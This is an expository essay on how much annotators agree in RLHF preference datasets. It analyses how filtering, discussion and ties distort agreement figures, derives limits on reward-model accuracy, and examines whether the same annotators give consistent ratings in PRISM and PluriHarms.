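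In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, Bai and colleagues found that crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time on average, a rate they called poor. The figure comes from a sample of 320 test pairs, so the margin of error is roughly five percentage points either way. Crowdworkers may have agreed with each other more often than this, because Anthropic let them define "helpful" and "harmful" themselves and they may have shared a standard that the researchers did not.

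An annotator's measured rate of agreement with the majority is inflated if their own vote counts towards that majority. Suppose three people choose between two responses by tossing coins. Each is in the minority only when the other two both choose the opposite response, which happens 25% of the time, so each agrees with the majority 75% of the time by chance.

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether AI assistants support human agency, avoids this error. In its study, 468 crowdworkers assessed 900 responses, and each response received an average of 5.2 assessments. Comparing each person's score with the mean of the other people's scores gave a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.320. An AI judge, OpenAI's o3, reached 0.583 when compared with the mean human score. So o3 was closer to the average opinion than a typical crowdworker was, but this doesn't show that the average opinion was right. Agreement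 between two individual crowdworkers would probably be lower than 0.320, because averaging several scores cancels out some of their noise.

A majority vote can also serve as a better label. In OpenAI's summarisation project, single labels matched the researchers' choices 72% of the time on comparisons that several people had labelled. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority of three labels raised this to 77%. If each labeller had matched the researchers on 72% of pairs independently of the others, the majority would have matched them on 81%:

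0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28 ≈ 0.81

The smaller gain suggests that labellers tended to disagree with the researchers on the same pairs. Those pairs may have been hard for everyone, or the labellers may have shared a different standard. OpenAI still collected only one label for most comparisons so that it could label more comparisons.

### Reported figures

Two other projects, InstructGPT and *Safe RLHF* (2023), measured agreement between annotators who compared responses. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. *Safe RLHF* collected separate judgements of helpfulness and safety. The table below adds their figures to those from OpenAI's summaries and HH-RLHF. The last column corrects for chance agreement of 50%.

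| Data | Comparison | Raw agreement | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries | Labeller with labeller | 72% | 0.44 |
| OpenAI summaries, one subset | Labeller with researcher | 77% | 0.54 |
| OpenAI summaries, same subset | Researcher with researcher | 73% | 0.46 |
| InstructGPT, training labellers | Labeller with labeller | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| InstructGPT, other labellers | Labeller with labeller | 77.3% | 0.55 |
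| HH-RLHF | Crowdworker with researcher | About 63% | 0.26 |
| Safe RLHF, helpfulness | Crowdworker with crowdworker | 69.0% | 0.38 |
| Safe RLHF, safety | Crowdworker with crowdworker | 66.5% | 0.33 |
| Safe RLHF, one overall preference | Crowdworker with crowdworker | 61.7% | 0.23 |

OpenAI's labellers seem to have agreed with the researchers more often than the researchers agreed with each other, but the difference is within the margin of error. This result comes from a subset of the data that contains only comparisons between summaries from a single model, because the researchers had labelled more of these than of any other kind. Across the whole training set, labellers agreed with researchers about 73% of the time.

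In the InstructGPT project, labellers who had produced none of the training data agreed with one another nearly five percentage points more often than the training labellers did. Agreement can therefore differ noticeably between two groups working on the same project.

The Safe RLHF figures show that agreement depends on what annotators are asked. Crowdworkers agreed more when they judged helpfulness and safety separately than when they gave one overall preference. Quality inspectors checked 10% of the labels, and approved at least 90% of the separate judgements but less than 80% of the overall preferences. To give an overall preference, each crowdworker has to decide how much safety should count against helpfulness, and people may weigh the two differently. Asking two questions removes that source of disagreement from the labels, but someone still has to choose the balance, which the Safe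 RLHF developers did during training.

HelpSteer3-Preference reports much higher agreement, a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.890, but measures it differently. Annotators compared responses on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Wang and colleagues calculated kappa after NVIDIA had filtered the data, so it covers only the three judgements per comparison that agreed best. It also excludes comparisons in which those three were more than two points apart or any annotator had judged neither response valid.

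The choice of weights also affects the result. Weighted kappa with quadratic weights squares the distance between two judgements, so a disagreement between −3 and 3 counts nine times as much as one between −1 and 1. A disagreement between 1 and 3 counts as much as one between −1 and 1, even though the annotators prefer different responses only in the second case.

Kappa also depends on how widely annotators spread their judgements. Widely spread judgements would produce larger disagreements by chance, so the same actual disagreement gives a higher kappa. Kappa was 0.896 for the general part of the dataset, where most judgements were near −2 or 2, and 0.857 for the multilingual part, where they clustered around the middle. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI, which supplied the general annotators, may have trained them to give stronger judgements. A rough calculation from the published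 figures gives an average squared disagreement of about 0.9 in both parts, so the lower multilingual kappa seems to reflect milder judgements rather than more disagreement.

### Strength of preference

Annotators agree more when one response is clearly better. In OpenAI's summarisation project, agreement between labellers and researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons (two summaries from the same trained policy) to about 85% for the most proficient labellers on the easiest (a model's summary and a human-written one). Researchers agreed with each other about 80% of the time on the easy comparisons and about 65% on the hard ones.

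The Llama 2 project produced similar evidence from a reward model. Meta asked annotators how much better their chosen response was. Its helpfulness reward model matched their choices in 80.7% of pairs where they said "significantly better", but only 54.7% where they said "negligibly better" or were unsure, which is close to the 50% expected by chance. This is indirect evidence about annotators, because the model might have missed small differences that people could judge consistently.

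Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, looked for the same pattern among HelpSteer3's annotators. They hid one annotator's vote at a time and considered only cases where all the remaining annotators chose the same response. They then averaged the strength of the visible votes, from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better), and checked whether the hidden vote was for the same response:

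| Average strength of visible votes | Hidden votes | Hidden vote for the same response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

Khorasani and colleagues conclude that stronger votes predict more reproducible choices. They caution that the 100% rates apply only where the other annotators were unanimous.

A more serious problem is that NVIDIA's filtering guaranteed the 100% results. If two visible votes average more than 1.5, at least one of them must be a 2 or a 3. A hidden vote for the other response would be at least three points away from it, and NVIDIA had already removed every comparison with a spread of more than two points. After filtering, a hidden vote could favor the other response only if both visible votes were "slightly better". The audit therefore cannot show whether strong preferences were more reproducible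 before the filtering.

Raw agreement after filtering can be calculated from the audit's counts. The 118 hidden votes that disagreed came from 118 different comparisons, out of 2,467 in the analysis. In all the others, the three retained annotators chose the same response. Pairs of retained annotators therefore agreed about 97% of the time. This figure is not comparable with the 72% for OpenAI's labellers, because NVIDIA had dropped the votes that fitted worst.

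### Higher figures from the same labels

Filtering a dataset can raise agreement without improving any of its labels. Suppose a dataset has 700 clear pairs, on which annotators agree 82% of the time, and 300 near-ties, on which they agree 50% of the time. Overall agreement is 72.4%. Dropping the near-ties raises it to 82% without changing any of the remaining labels.

When OpenAI calculated agreement between labellers and researchers, it left out comparisons in which either was indifferent. Anthropic's 63% agreement might also have been lower if HH-RLHF had included ties and the weakest preferences.

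Keeping only the judgements that agree best raises measured agreement even more. If five people choose between two responses by tossing coins, at least three will choose the same one. Keeping three matching votes and discarding the other two gives 100% agreement, even though the votes were random. The effect is smaller in HelpSteer3 because it uses a six-point scale and some comparisons had only three or four annotators, but the selection still raises agreement.

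Weighted kappa for helpfulness in HelpSteer2 similarly rose from 0.465 to 0.706. The dataset's developers had kept the three ratings that agreed best out of up to five. The company supplying the annotators had also put every rating through at least two human reviews, which may have corrected real mistakes. The two figures do not show how much of the increase came from selecting ratings and how much from reviewing them.

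Researchers may have good reasons to remove contested pairs, such as building a test with clear answers, but removing them does not necessarily make the remaining data better for training. OpenAI found that removing low-confidence labels generally made its reward models less accurate.

Agreement also rises when annotators confer. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built *DeepResearch RewardBench* to test how well reward models judge long research reports written by AI systems. Three annotators with PhD-level training independently ranked the reports for each task, then discussed the cases where they differed. Agreement rose from 63% to about 85%, and the researchers discarded cases that still had no consensus.

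The initial 63% may represent better agreement than the same figure for HH-RLHF. Many tasks involved ranking three or four reports, and two people are much less likely to produce the same ranking of four reports by chance than to pick the same one of two. The benchmark's designers had also deliberately made the task hard by selecting reports with similar lengths and scores.

The later figure of 85% is harder to interpret because the rankings were no longer independent after discussion. Discussion may reveal a mistake that one annotator had missed, or a hesitant annotator may give way to a confident one. Either way, the agreement does not show whether a new annotator would rank the reports the same way. OpenAI's researchers saw a similar rise, to about 95% agreement, on comparisons they had discussed. A fair test of whether discussion improves labels would compare the discussed labels with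 the judgements of people who took no part in the discussion.

### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Annotators can agree and all be wrong, even when they work independently. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to check AI responses for ten kinds of error. On a subset checked by several people, agreement measured by AC1 ranged from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals of reasonable requests, which the researchers regarded as good. Most crowdworkers were also paying attention, since they rated a planted response written for a different prompt below the genuine one more than 97% of the time.

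In another experiment, hidden instructions told the language models to answer cautiously or assertively. Crowdworkers checked all the responses, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The table gives the share of responses in which each group found factual errors, leaving out refusals:

| Style of response | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
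| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the responses became more assertive, crowdworkers found fewer factual errors while the researchers found more. In assertive responses, the researchers found about 11 times as many errors as the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

The researchers checked only about 60 responses in each style, so the rise from 12.5% to 24.6% could be due to chance, but chance cannot plausibly explain the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%. The researchers also acknowledge that their own judgements are not strictly unbiased.

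Preference labels can have the same weakness. When separate groups of crowdworkers rated overall quality and assertiveness, the two ratings correlated at 0.68. A factual error also lowered overall quality scores much less than a refusal did. A reward model trained on such judgements could learn to favour confident answers, including wrong ones.

Using more crowdworkers would not necessarily have helped. The crowdworkers' error labels already combined several people's answers, normally by majority vote. If only one of four people looks up a claim and finds it is wrong, the majority vote discards that finding.

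## How accurate a reward model can be when annotators disagree

InstructGPT's training labellers chose the same response 72.6% of the time, but a reward model could match their labels more often than that. In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) cite a 2017 review that identified 20 systems, in six papers, that beat the agreement rate. They also found the claim that agreement limits a model's performance in widely cited papers, university lectures and textbook authors' slides. A version of this claim was the main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016).

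A reward model can match an annotator more often than another annotator does. When two annotators label the same pair, both labels contain noise, but a model that always picks the more popular response adds no noise of its own.

Richie and colleagues showed that a model can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other. They simulated two annotators who assigned one of two labels at random, with probabilities that depended on a single number, and trained a simple model on 1,000 of their labels. On new items, Cohen's kappa was about 0.16 between the annotators and 0.35 between the model and an annotator. Because the two labels were equally common, those figures correspond to raw agreement of 58% and 67.5%. In further simulations, the annotators also used information that the model did not have. When that information mattered enough, the model agreed with an annotator less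 often than the annotators agreed with each other.

### Deriving the ceiling

The accuracy ceiling is the highest pairwise accuracy any predictor could reach when annotators disagree. A short derivation shows how far the agreement rate determines this ceiling.

For one preference pair, let p be the share of annotators who prefer the first response, and let d = |2p − 1|. The value of d is 0 when annotators divide evenly and 1 when they are unanimous. Two annotators agree when both choose the first response or both choose the second:

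chance of agreement = p² + (1 − p)² = (1 + d²) / 2

The best predictor picks the more popular response, so it matches one fresh label with this probability:

best accuracy = (1 + d) / 2

If 80% of annotators prefer the first response, d is 0.6. Two randomly chosen annotators agree 68% of the time, but the best predictor matches a randomly chosen annotator 80% of the time.

Over a whole dataset, average agreement a depends on the average of d², while the ceiling depends on the average of d. Knowing a fixes the average of d² at 2a − 1. It does not fix the average of d, but it does limit it:

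- Since d lies between 0 and 1, d² is never larger than d. The average of d is therefore at least 2a − 1.
- The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. The average of d is therefore at most √(2a − 1).

Putting these limits into the formula for best accuracy gives:

a ≤ accuracy ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

The ceiling is thus at least as high as the agreement rate. At 72.6% agreement, it lies between 72.6% and 83.6%. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT's reward models agreed 72.4% of the time with the labellers whose data they were trained on. This accuracy is close to the agreement rate, but it may have been as much as 11 points below the ceiling. The simulation by Richie and colleagues also fits the formula, which allows accuracy of up to 70% when agreement is 58%.

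### Two datasets with the same agreement

Very different datasets can have an agreement rate of 72.6%. In an evenly contested dataset, annotators divide 84% to 16% on every pair. In an all-or-nothing dataset, they are unanimous on 45% of pairs and toss coins on the rest. These extremes produce the two ends of the range:

| | Evenly contested | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators agree | 72.6% | 72.6% |
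| Ceiling against one fresh label | 83.6% | 72.6% |
| Ceiling against a majority of three | 93% | 72.6% |
| Three annotators unanimous | 59% | 59% |
| Four annotators unanimous | 49% | 52% |
| Four annotators divide 3–1 | 40% | 27% |
| Four annotators divide 2–2 | 11% | 21% |

The difference matters most when developers test a model against majority votes. In the evenly contested dataset, a majority of three picks the more popular response about 93% of the time (0.836³ + 3 × 0.836² × 0.164), so voting removes much of the noise. Voting does not help in the all-or-nothing dataset, because the majority of three coin tosses is as unpredictable as one toss.

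A developer cannot tell from three labels per pair which kind of dataset they have. The chance that three annotators are unanimous is (1 + 3d²) / 4, which again depends only on d², so its average is (3a − 1) / 2 for every dataset with agreement a.

With four labels, the chance of unanimity is (1 + 6d² + d⁴) / 8, and the d⁴ term differs between the extremes. But the difference in unanimity is only three percentage points, so it would take about 1,000 pairs to make it twice the standard error. The 3–1 and 2–2 splits are more informative, and a few hundred pairs should be enough to tell the extremes apart.

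Another test is to compare how often an annotator agrees with one colleague and with the majority of three others. In OpenAI's summarisation project, labellers comparing summaries from one model agreed with each other 68.6% of the time and with a majority of at least three others 74.4% of the time. With exactly three others, the predicted rate of agreement with the majority is 74.4% if every comparison is equally contested, and 68.6% if labellers are unanimous on some comparisons and evenly split on the rest. For summaries from a larger model, the rate rose only from 70.8% to 73.1%, between the two predictions of 70.8% and 76.9%. Each figure has a standard error of two or three points, so the results suggest that voting helps but don't establish how much.

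### Estimating the ceiling from a few labels

The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any predictor could reach. If p is the probability that an annotator prefers the first of two options, the Bayes error is the smaller of p and 1 − p, averaged over all items, and the accuracy ceiling is one minus that average. In *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) proposed estimating the Bayes error directly from people's uncertainty, without training a model. Researchers can collect several labels per item and use the observed share of annotators who prefer the first option in place of p.

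An accuracy ceiling estimated from only a few labels per item tends to be too high. If three people each toss a coin, the more common side makes up 75% of the tosses on average, although nobody can correctly predict a new toss more than 50% of the time. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves that the estimate of the lowest achievable error is never too high on average, and that its bias shrinks slowly for items on which people are nearly evenly divided. For an image dataset with about 50 labels per item and very few ambiguous images, it shows that the bias was below 0.3 percentage points. Preference datasets usually have at most five labels per pair, and annotators are nearly evenly divided on many of the pairs.

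*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) gives two ceilings on model accuracy for a dataset in which panels of five professional designers compared AI-generated graphic designs. The designers were unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, divided 4–1 on 36.1% and divided 3–2 on 46.6%. The first ceiling, 74.1%, is the average share of designers who sided with the majority, which Zhu and colleagues describe as one designer's accuracy against the other four. The second, 76.7%, is the accuracy of a model that gets every 5–0 and 4–1 pair right and guesses on the rest.

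Five people choosing by coin toss would score 68.75% by either method. The paper gives 62.5% for the majority share, but that is the chance of a 3–2 split. The published splits show that two designers agreed on 57.6% of pairs, so the maximum accuracy for predicting one designer's new label is between 57.6% and 69.5%. The maximum for predicting a panel's majority could be as high as 83%, but the published calculations don't establish what it is.

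The 74.1% also includes each designer's own vote in the majority. Without that vote, and with ties counted as half right, designers agreed with the majority of the other four only 60.2% of the time. The model Zhu and colleagues trained scored 61.1%, well below their ceiling but about the same as a designer.

Different statistical corrections for small numbers of labels can give very different results. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, applied several to a dataset of emotion labels with an average of 3.4 annotators per text. With seven emotion categories, the estimated Bayes error ranged from 25.8% to 39.1% depending on the method, so the same classifier seemed either far below the accuracy limit or slightly above it. The only claim that held in all of Inoshita's checks was that at least a third of the classifier's errors were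 unavoidable.

### What the derivation assumes

The formula for the ceiling assumes that annotators work independently. Suppose they label pairs at random, except for 20% of pairs, where they copy a colleague's answer. Agreement rises from 50% to 60%, and the formula then gives a ceiling of up to 72%, although a fresh, independent label would still be random. NVIDIA's filtering of HelpSteer3 has a similar effect.

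Annotators must also be interchangeable, meaning that anyone in the same pool could have given the label. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that a 50–50 split can arise because everyone is undecided, because two camps hold firm and opposite views, or because people with no preference had to choose. Single anonymous labels look the same in all three cases, and the ceiling is 50% in each. But if there are two firm camps, a model given each annotator's identity could be right every time. Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote their own messages to the chatbot, so a reward model might partly identify them by their writing style and exceed the calculated ceiling.

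The labels used to estimate agreement need to be collected under the same conditions as the test labels. Ushio and colleagues describe an image dataset whose extra labels came from people looking at shrunken pictures, which made the task harder than when the original labels were collected. The estimated Bayes error was higher than an existing classifier's error rate, which would be impossible if both sets of labels had followed the same distribution.

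Finally, the formula does not account for ties. When annotators have to choose between responses they consider equal, their choices are effectively random, which lowers the ceiling. Dropping ties raises both agreement and the ceiling, but the two figures then apply only to the remaining pairs.

### The ceiling for HH-RLHF

If Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with each other as often as they agreed with its researchers (about 63% of the time), a reward model's maximum accuracy on HH-RLHF would be between 63% and about 75%. The Llama model that Le and colleagues trained on the helpful part of HH-RLHF scored 72.6% on held-out pairs. On that assumption, more training or a better model could add at most about three points.

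The 63% is only a proxy for agreement among crowdworkers, which may have been higher. At 68% agreement, the ceiling could be as high as 80%. Bai and colleagues also suspected that the sample behind their figure was poor, because their reward model scored several points lower on it than on the full test set. The agreement rate can't be much lower than 63%, because any rate below about 60% would put the highest possible ceiling under the 72.6% accuracy that a model has already reached.

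Other evidence also suggests that HH-RLHF's labels are noisy. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, swapped the chosen and rejected responses in some pairs from four datasets and trained reward models on the altered data. As they swapped more pairs, the models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50% faster for HH-RLHF and a set of chatbot comparisons than for UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF. Shen and colleagues suggest that HH-RLHF may have had more noise to begin with.

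Label noise affects accuracy differently in training data than in test data. When Shen and colleagues swapped 30% of the training labels, their reward models still achieved between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, because most labels still marked the better response. The low end is a serious loss, since 79% of a best accuracy of 70% is only 55%, close to chance. Randomly swapping 30% of the test labels would limit even a perfect model to 70% accuracy.

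### Comparing transfer to targets with different ceilings

Noisy target labels pull every reward model's accuracy towards 50%, which also narrows the gaps between models. If every label has the same chance of being wrong, the effect is:

measured accuracy − 0.5 = (2 × ceiling − 1) × (accuracy on noise-free labels − 0.5)

With a ceiling of 75%, the multiplier is 0.5, so a true transfer gap of 20 points shows up as 10.

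One way to correct for annotator disagreement is to divide how far a model's accuracy exceeds 50% by how far the ceiling does, where the ceiling is the highest accuracy the disagreement allows. Suppose a reward model scores 65% on a dataset with a ceiling of 75%, and 70% on another with a ceiling of 90%. It achieves 60% of the possible improvement over guessing on the noisier dataset (15 / 25) and 50% on the cleaner one (20 / 40). By this measure, it carried over better to the noisier dataset, despite its lower raw score there.

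*TripScore* (2025) applies a related correction to an automatic scoring method for AI-written travel plans. Travel specialists compared two plans and could choose either one or neither, and pairs of specialists agreed 71.7% of the time. Assuming equal noise throughout, *TripScore* calculates that a specialist gives the correct answer 83.9% of the time, and that the scoring method's raw accuracy of 60.3% corresponds to 68.9% on noise-free labels. As a check, the same assumption implies that all three specialists would agree on 59.4% of comparisons, close to the observed 59.0%. This check is somewhat informative with three options, but with two it would always succeed, because the rate of unanimity among three people would always equal (3a − 1) / 2, where a is the pairwise agreement rate.

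If the ceiling is unknown, researchers can compare the source-trained model with a target-trained model instead:

share of accuracy retained = (source-trained accuracy − 0.5) / (target-trained accuracy − 0.5)

The noise multiplier cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. In the experiments by Le and colleagues, the Llama model trained on UltraFeedback had almost the same transfer gap on HelpSteer3 (8.1 points) as on Anthropic Helpful (8.0 points). But it retained 73% of the target-trained model's advantage over guessing on HelpSteer3 and only 65% on Anthropic Helpful, so it transferred worse to Anthropic Helpful despite the nearly equal gaps. This method needs a good target-trained model, so for PKU-SafeRLHF the best score from any source should replace the target-trained model's score.

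An estimated ceiling is usually a range, so researchers should calculate the result at both ends. For Anthropic Helpful, the lower limit is 72.6%, the score of the model trained on that dataset, and the upper limit is about 75%, the stand-in agreement rate. The Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful, which is between 43% and 49% of the possible improvement over guessing.

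Correcting for noise moves accuracy further from 50%, so it lowers the score of a reward model that is below 50% because it follows a standard opposed to the annotators'. SteamSHP-XL, for example, scored 34.2% on Anthropic Harmless and would score about 18% after correction if the ceiling there were 75%.

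## Whether the same annotator gives the same answer twice

Test-retest consistency is how often an annotator gives the same judgement on seeing the same item again. Researchers measure it to tell whether disagreement between annotators comes from inconsistency or from lasting differences, because the labels alone don't show whether either annotator would make the same choice again. Suppose two annotators agree on 70% of pairs. If each repeats only 70% of their own choices, inconsistency could account for all of the disagreement, but if each repeats 95%, most of it must come from lasting differences between them.

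### Four checks on one person's judgements

Ghafouri and colleagues describe four checks, of which the test-retest check is the simplest:

| Check | What the annotator judges | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Test-retest | The same item at a later time | Repeated items, ideally in separate sessions |
| Rewording | Two versions of an item that ask the same thing in different words | Pairs of equivalent versions |
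| Order | The same two responses with their positions swapped | The same comparison in both orders |
| Same value | Different items that bear on one value, such as privacy | Several items per value, with a record of who judged them |

For choices between two responses, the first three checks measure the share of items on which the annotator's choice stays the same. Someone who tosses a coin each time would score about 50%. For ratings out of 100, Ghafouri and colleagues count two scores as consistent if they differ by no more than a set amount, such as 15 points. The last check uses the correlation between a person's ratings of related items.

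Swapping the order of the two responses the second time can reveal a problem that plain repetition misses. Suppose an annotator reads 80% of pairs carefully and picks the left response in the rest. If the order never changes, the annotator repeats every choice, so self-agreement is 100%. Swapping the responses lowers it to 80%.

Passing all four checks does not make a judgement valid, because someone can consistently judge a quality other than the intended one.

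Most preference datasets cannot be used for these checks because the same person rarely judges the same output twice. A repeat judgement costs as much as a new label, and developers usually prefer to cover more prompts or ask more people. Many datasets also lack rewordings, reliable annotator identifiers or records of when each judgement took place.

How much consistency to expect depends on the task. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) reports on its author's own grammatical labels for medieval Latin documents. Many of the same phrases came up again weeks or months later, and the new labels matched the old ones more than 99% of the time. Unlike grammar, most questions about which response is better have no explicit rules.

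### Repeated ratings in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repeats in PRISM, where participants wrote their own messages and rated the replies with a slider. The interface recorded each rating as a score out of 100 but did not show participants the number. Among 683 pairs of near-duplicate items rated by the same person, 136 (19.9%) had scores at least 15 points apart.

Only 65 of those 136 pairs had identical responses. In most of the others, the person had sent the same message but received a different reply, which may have deserved a different score. Ghafouri and colleagues then kept the 44 pairs in which the message, response and model were all the same, and sorted them into four classes:

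| Class | Cases | Average gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude (no opinion behind the rating) | 25 (57%) | 36.5 points | A routine reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference (an opinion formed on the spot) | 14 (32%) | 33.1 points | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact (confusion or inattention) | 4 (9%) | 31.0 points | A reply that only repeated the user's message, rated 47 and 1 |
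| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | 22.0 points | A reply agreeing with a political statement, rated 63 and 85 |

They recommend excluding non-attitudes, asking better questions where people construct preferences, fixing the task where it causes artefacts, and training on genuine preferences.

The 57% applies only to the 44 sampled cases, which were all included because their scores differed by 15 points or more, so it isn't the share of all PRISM ratings with no opinion behind them. The 25 non-attitudes make up less than 4% of the 683 candidate pairs, but that isn't a reliable rate either, since people without an opinion can give two similar scores by chance.

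The classes also depend heavily on the researchers' own judgement of the content. Ghafouri and colleagues classed as non-attitudes all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and other generic messages, seven of the eight on factual questions, and none of the other 18. They take this pattern as evidence that the classes are meaningful, but they had used the type of content, and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it, to assign the classes. They acknowledge that the ratings alone cannot distinguish a missing opinion from a very unstable one.

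Many of the 44 cases may come from a single turn rather than from repeats over time, because after the opening message PRISM shows two responses from the same model, and these can be identical. Several of the published examples are remarks from the middle of a conversation, which few people would type twice. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that the participant has to choose one of the two responses, and that ratings in PRISM average 81.7 for chosen responses and 54.1 for the rest. Someone who must choose between identical texts might move the sliders apart to mark the choice. The greeting with three different ratings is more likely to be a real repeat.

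*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports 44 cases, not selected for inconsistency, in which one person rated the same response to the same message more than once. The median gap between ratings was 1 point. The average gap was 5.8 points, compared with 35.4 when different people rated the same response. In nearly all of these cases, the duplicate responses were answers to a single message, so the ratings show that people can place a slider precisely but not that their opinions last.

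Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of similar pairs. That figure seems to come from a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs. Kirk and colleagues count 42,306 pairs of competing responses to opening messages, so the larger pool probably consists mainly of different answers to the same message, which annotators are supposed to score differently.

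### Reworded prompts in PluriHarms

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate 150 prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful a helpful answer would be. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched for pairs of prompts with similar meanings. They found seven, which gave 673 cases where one person had rated both prompts in a pair. In 240 of these (35.7%), the two ratings were at least 15 points apart.

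That headline rate includes differences that Ghafouri and colleagues themselves considered justified. They judged four of the seven pairs to differ in real harm. For example, one prompt asks how a school records grades, and its partner asks what personal details the school keeps about its pupils. On these four pairs, 106 of the gaps were in the direction they had predicted, and only 31 gaps of more than 15 points went the other way. (The paper's main text and appendix define the categories for these pairs differently, but only the appendix's definition fits the counts.)

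The other three pairs provide the actual rewording test:

| Subject of the pair | Average rating of each version | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Overall, 16.7% of the 281 comparisons differed by more than 30 points. One person rated the two reactor prompts 100 and 0.

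These prompts may not be equivalent. One researcher decided whether each pair was. Li and colleagues had used a language model to write 11 versions of each original prompt, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept no more than two, so two similar prompts are probably versions that were meant to differ in harm. The group as a whole rated one reactor prompt 15 points higher than the other, which random inconsistency would not produce. They may have reacted to the wording or seen a real difference.

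PluriHarms also has no identical repeats, so it can't show how much ratings would vary without rewording. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored texts on a numerical scale. Even on texts where they had originally agreed, their scores shifted, mostly by up to 25 points. Ghafouri and colleagues chose a 15-point threshold because it was about one standard deviation of the shifts in each person's scores. If such shifts are normally distributed around zero, about a third of them will exceed one standard deviation, however small the shifts are. The 16.7% is stronger evidence than the 35.7% because its 30-point threshold is more demanding.

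Neither dataset shows how often a preference label would change. If someone rates two responses 90 and 80 on Monday, then 70 and 60 on Thursday, both ratings have dropped by 20 points, but the person still prefers the same response.

### Removing the least consistent annotators

To see whether inconsistency affects group verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues gave each PluriHarms annotator a score for each theme, such as self-harm or privacy. The score is the variance of the person's ratings within the theme divided by the variance expected from a random group of that person's ratings. A score near 1 means the person's ratings vary about as much within the theme as across all prompts.

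People with below-median ratios gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than people with above-median ratios. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency leans towards permissive judgements rather than being neutral noise. They also report that removing inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

The details support a smaller figure than the published 18.6%. The researchers simulated panels of five people and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Panels drawn from the more consistent half reached a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. The 18.6% seems to add the two together (28 of 150 is 18.7%), although only the 17 changes result from removing the less consistent half. Removing a random half would also change some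 verdicts, especially since PluriHarms concentrates on borderline prompts, but the simulation didn't include that comparison.

The ratio is also a doubtful measure of inconsistency, because prompts within a theme differ in how harmful they are. Suppose two people each use the full scale across the dataset. One rates five self-harm prompts between 90 and 95. The other rates them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 95, according to how dangerous they are. The second person has the higher ratio but may have judged more carefully. The first person also has the higher average, so part of the link between consistency and strictness may come from ratings bunching at the top of the scale.

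### The argument and the replies to it

Ghafouri and colleagues use these results in a broader argument, which has five steps:

1. RLHF treats every annotation as a measurement of a preference that the annotator holds.
2. People often answer without a settled preference, or form one from whatever the question brings to mind.
3. A settled preference should survive repetition, rewording and a change of order.
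4. Annotations in PRISM and PluriHarms often fail such tests, and the failures are systematic.
5. Reward models therefore learn some effects of the questioning as if they were human values, so developers should test annotations before or while deciding how to combine them.

The second step draws on survey research, including a 1964 study in which the political scientist Philip Converse found that the same people's answers on several political issues correlated only weakly over time. It is less clear how far this applies to preference pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete responses is sometimes more direct than answering an abstract political question, and that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

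The third step needs a qualification, because people can change their answers for good reasons. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) had annotators label the same texts before and after their main task to study how their competence developed. A changed label may mean that the annotator has learned to do the task better. Changes can also follow a pattern. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had an expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label them, then repeat the task months later. The expert placed the boundaries in much the same places but changed many labels, mostly by starting a similar sequence of labels one step earlier or later.

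The fourth step is the weakest, for the reasons given above. The two datasets show that large inconsistencies occur, but not how common they are in preference data.

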